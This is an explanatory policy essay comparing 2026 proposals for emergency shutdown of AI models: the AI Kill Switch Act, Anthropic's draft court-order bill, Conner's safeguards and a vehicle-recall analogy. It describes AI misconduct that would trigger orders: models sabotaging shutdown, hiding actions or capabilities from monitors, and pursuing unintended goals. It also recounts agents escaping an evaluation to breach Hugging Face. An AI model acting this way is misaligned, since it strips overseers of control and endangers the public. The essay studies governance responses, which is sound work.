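A review before launch can miss dangers that appear only once people are using a model. Two proposals from 2026 would let the government stop a model quickly when danger is imminent. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Department of Homeland Security issue the order itself, while a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in the autumn would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge to issue it.

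### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, the company offers it to others through an online service, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

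The revenue test could leave out the newest models. A model launched in March earned nothing the year before, so the bill might not cover it until the following January, unless revenue from the company's older models counts. Homeland Security could fix this when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days and every year after.

A covered company would have to keep the technical means to stop running a model, cut off particular users or shut the model down completely. It would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means any of these:

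- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the damage reaches $100 million.
- The model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss of control.

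Most of these require no harm. A coding assistant that switched off a safety check without permission would arguably count as a loss of control.

Under Lieu and Moran's bill, the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of CISA, could issue an order after deciding that an incident had occurred and consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over any system "that can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower because it would not allow an order against a system that could cause such harm but has not yet had an incident.

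The department would also have to consider rules that start with milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals, and found that proportionality was one of the regimes' guiding principles. In the invented dispute, an order that disabled only the model's ability to write attack code would let hospital staff keep using it for everything else.

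Suppose the department orders a shutdown on 1 March. The developer has until 3 March to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the model stays off in the meantime. The secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The developer can also petition the D.C. Circuit until 30 April. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule, and the order has no expiry date. Officials don't have to hear the developer before they act, although they must send Congress a report on the decision.

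A developer that defied the order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, or up to $200 million after ten days. Other violations would carry penalties of up to $2 million a day. The department would have to offer a hearing before imposing either penalty. A company that earned $20 billion a year from a model would take in about $55 million a day, so paying the fine might cost it less than obeying. The department's power to have the attorney general sue may therefore matter more, since defying a judge is much riskier than accumulating fines.

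### Why testing falls outside the bill

An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Without this exclusion, developers would have a reason to test less. Testers deliberately try to make a model resist shutdown or deceive its monitors, and the developer would have to report each success and might lose the model.

But the exclusion may also cover the best-known case of AI agents escaping control, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation of an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, so the breach might fall outside it for that reason too. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, but their draft is dated 13 July, eight days before that disclosure, so they probably wrote it with other dangers in mind.

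Homeland Security could argue that the test ended when the agents left the test environment. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's environment. The developer would answer that "other structured testing" has no such limit. Congress could settle this by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment, and by covering models that a company uses internally.

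The bypass in the invented dispute is clearly outside the bill before launch, because only testers have used it.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework that called for a way to "block or deter deployment" of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. The company then turned its ideas into a draft bill and shared it with a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October, and Anthropic confirmed it was genuine, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*.

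Under Anthropic's proposed bill, the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster, meaning more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, which come from California law. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An outside evaluator that found such a danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, as under the FRONTIER Act.

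Commerce would then have to ask the federal district court in Washington for an order. As Hashim describes the draft, the department would make its own detailed case, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider how the order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not mention the harm from leaving the model running. A judge would probably consider that anyway, since the case would be about an imminent catastrophe, but the omission would give the developer an argument.

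The draft goes further than the Kill Switch Act in one respect, by also letting a court stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, made this point in a reply that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced and criticised in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

The draft's effect on the government's other powers is less clear. BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the draft would bar every other federal agency and officer from halting a model. That would protect Anthropic from another order like the letter Commerce sent it in June. But Cimino wrote that the new power "doesn't replace" export controls or the government's other national security powers. If he is right, Commerce could avoid the judge by sending another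 such letter.

Anthropic has an interest in the answer. The government had forced it to withdraw two models, and it was fighting the Pentagon in court and preparing to sell shares to the public. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays a Punchbowl report, based on unnamed sources, that the company had also objected to a provision in a Senate bill that would give Commerce a lasting injunction power. The same sources said that Anthropic had pushed for public disclosure of the risks from its systems, so it did not oppose every rule that would bind it.

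Anthropic's interest in the bill is a reason to read the draft carefully, but it does not make the argument for involving a judge wrong. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the draft's emergency power was weaker than the FRONTIER Act's. He added that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit that power if they didn't trust the executive branch to use it responsibly.

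### What each bill could stop

| Situation | Homeland Security order under the Kill Switch Act | Court order under Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Testers find the bypass before launch | No, because nothing has happened outside testing | Almost certainly not, because free tools already make the same attacks possible |
| After launch, attackers use the bypass on hospitals and 12 patients die | Probably, if the attack counts as conduct the developer did not intend | Only with evidence that much worse attacks are imminent |
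| An agent on sale hides its actions from a monitor but does no damage | Yes | Only with evidence of an imminent catastrophe |
| Reviewers find that a model on sale could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon | No, because no incident has occurred | Perhaps, if Commerce can show that someone is likely to use it soon |

Neither bill would settle the invented dispute before launch. The Kill Switch Act responds to incidents, so a finding alone, however alarming, would not be enough for an order. Anthropic's draft would let the government act on a finding before anyone was hurt, but only if the danger was catastrophic and imminent. A law could combine a trigger based on findings with an order from an agency, as the FRONTIER Act does, so lawmakers can choose who decides separately from what must be proved.

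### An agency's order or a judge's

American law already uses both methods for dangerous workplaces. A federal inspector who finds an imminent danger in a mine can order the miners out at once, and the operator can contest the order afterwards. In most other workplaces, the government has to ask a judge for an order. Cimino compared Anthropic's proposal to this second procedure. Mowshowitz replied that a judge can grant the order before hearing the employer, so in practice the government can still act first. An order granted this way lasts at most five days.

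An agency is usually faster. Commerce got Anthropic's models taken offline within five hours of sending its letter in June. A judge can also act within hours, but she would struggle to do so on a technical question that the law requires her to decide without relying on the government's experts. She would have to either trust Commerce more than the draft is meant to allow or take longer than the emergency allows.

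The agency also has more relevant expertise than a judge, but the Kill Switch Act would give the power to the secretary of homeland security, while most of that expertise is in Commerce. Homeland Security has CISA, which knows how attackers break into networks, but CAISI's model testers work in Commerce. The secretary would have to consult Commerce but could reject its advice. A judge could hear experts from both sides and appoint her own. In the invented dispute, a hearing might be the first time anyone independent compared the developer's tests on current software with the reviewers' results.

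Secrecy is a problem under either method. Homeland Security could base an order on intelligence it never showed the developer, and the bill exempts companies' submissions from public records laws. Court filings are public unless a judge seals them. Judges can examine classified evidence in private, but a developer whose lawyers lack clearance may be unable to respond to it.

A mistaken shutdown interrupts the work of everyone who relies on the model, including hospitals, but officials can reverse it. They may be unable to reverse the harm if a model escapes or helps someone release a pathogen. Mowshowitz therefore wants the government to take a model down first and allow a quick court challenge afterward. His reasoning is strong for the gravest dangers but much weaker for something like the bypass, which mostly makes existing attacks easier.

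The best argument for having a judge decide is the risk of abuse. Judge Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them. An official who can shut down a product within hours can win concessions from a company just by mentioning that power. A threat to go to court is weaker because the official would need evidence that might persuade a judge. But that protection disappears if the same official can use export controls instead.

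Combining the two methods seems better than using either alone. Officials could order a short shutdown that would lapse unless a judge extended it. Anthropic's June framework listed this as an option, with "provisional remedies" that would end after a set period unless a court upheld them. Published accounts of the October draft do not describe such a step. Under intelligence surveillance law, the attorney general can similarly approve an emergency wiretap but must apply to a judge within seven days.

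A wrongful seven-day shutdown would still hurt the developer, and officials might issue a new order each time one expired. Congress could forbid a second order based on the same evidence. Under the Kill Switch Act, by comparison, the developer has to start the case, and the model stays off while the case is pending.

### Conner's limits on restricting a model

Writing for the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner proposes a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly an override by Congress. These conditions would apply whichever law officials used, covering export-control letters as well as any new halting orders, so officials could not choose the law with the weakest safeguards.

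Conner worries about favouritism as well as punishment. He writes that, without public rules, an administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a model as a "trusted partner" before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. Disclosure would expose such a decision better than a lawsuit would, because the excluded party might otherwise never learn of it.

The proposal is an outline that does not specify how long a restriction could last, what officials would have to prove or how Congress would override them. The override is the hardest part to draft because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by a vote that bypasses the president. Congress would therefore have to pass a bill, which the president could veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border,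 and he vetoed the resolution.

Congress could avoid the veto problem by making each restriction expire after, say, 60 days unless Congress passed a law to extend it. The president would then need Congress's agreement to keep the restriction in place. But Congress often fails to pass laws on time, so a justified restriction could end while the danger remained.

According to MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute*, the Congressional Research Service also lists the option of letting the courts resolve the disputes before Congress acts. That option has become less attractive since the July report because courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, and the only known lawsuit over the June export-control order ended without a ruling.

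### How a vehicle recall works

Car safety law has a procedure for nearly the same problem, in which a regulator thinks a product is dangerous and its maker disagrees. The statute, 49 U.S.C. 30118 and the sections after it, lets the transportation secretary decide, acting through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

1. NHTSA makes an initial decision that a vehicle has a safety defect. It must notify the maker immediately, include the information behind the decision and publish a notice.
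2. The maker can present evidence and arguments that there is no defect, or that the defect does not affect safety. Other interested people can also comment.
3. If NHTSA still finds a defect, it must order the maker to notify owners and remedy the defect.
4. The maker generally chooses whether to repair the vehicle, replace it or refund the price. If the remedy is inadequate, NHTSA can order specific action.
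5. If the maker refuses to comply, the government can sue, and a judge decides whether the defect exists.

In the invented dispute, the reviewers would have to show the developer how they got 30 successes in 100 attempts. The developer could reply with its tests on current software before anything became binding. If the developer lost, it could choose its own remedy, perhaps one that interfered less with hospital security staff than the conversation-wide filter. The regulator would then check whether the remedy worked.

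Manufacturers begin most recalls themselves. The law requires them to report a safety defect once they know of one, and NHTSA's rules give them five working days. The Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days for an incident report.

The court stage can take years when judges do not defer to the agency. In 1983 the government sued General Motors to force a recall of about 1.1 million 1980 cars whose rear brakes allegedly locked too soon. The judge examined the evidence afresh and ruled for the company in 1987, and an appeals court agreed in 1988, when the cars were eight years old. Anthropic's draft would also have judges decide without deference, so it would need strict deadlines to work in an emergency.

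In a later case, *United States v. Chrysler* (1998), an appeals court refused to enforce NHTSA's order that Chrysler recall about 91,000 cars because their seat-belt anchors had failed a strength test. The court ruled that the agency had not told carmakers clearly enough how it would run the test. An AI developer that failed a secret test, such as a classified benchmark, could make a similar argument.

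### Where the comparison with cars fails

The statute does not let NHTSA order a recall until the maker has had a chance to answer. That delay is more workable for a mechanical defect, which causes accidents at a fairly steady rate, than for a new way to bypass an AI model's safeguards, which thousands of people can copy within a day of its publication. Congress would therefore need to authorize short-term emergency orders for AI.

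Recall law is also poorly suited to misuse. In 2023, state attorneys general asked NHTSA to recall millions of Hyundai and Kia cars that thieves could start without a key. NHTSA declined to treat the weakness as a safety defect, citing the thieves' criminal conduct. The companies offered owners a free software update anyway. The bypass in the invented dispute raises the same difficulty, because the model becomes dangerous when a criminal uses it. An AI law would have to allow a weak safeguard to count as a defect.

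In other ways a recall is easier for AI. Many owners never take a recalled car to a garage, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter for every customer at once. It can also leave the filter off for users whose identity it has checked.

The comparison fails entirely for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A carmaker can find most owners through registration records, but a developer has no list of who holds copies of its weights and no way to change those copies. Users can also remove a filter the developer supplied. The Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a model through an online service, so it might not apply to a developer that only published the weights. Lieu spoke of hacks by "advanced closed-weight models" when he urged Congress to act in August (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year amid ongoing*,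 2026).

Conner would also apply his safeguards to restrictions on open-weight models. A halting order could make the developer remove its download page and stop American cloud companies from running the model, but people who already had the weights could keep using them on their own computers. For these models, the government would have to require the fix before release.
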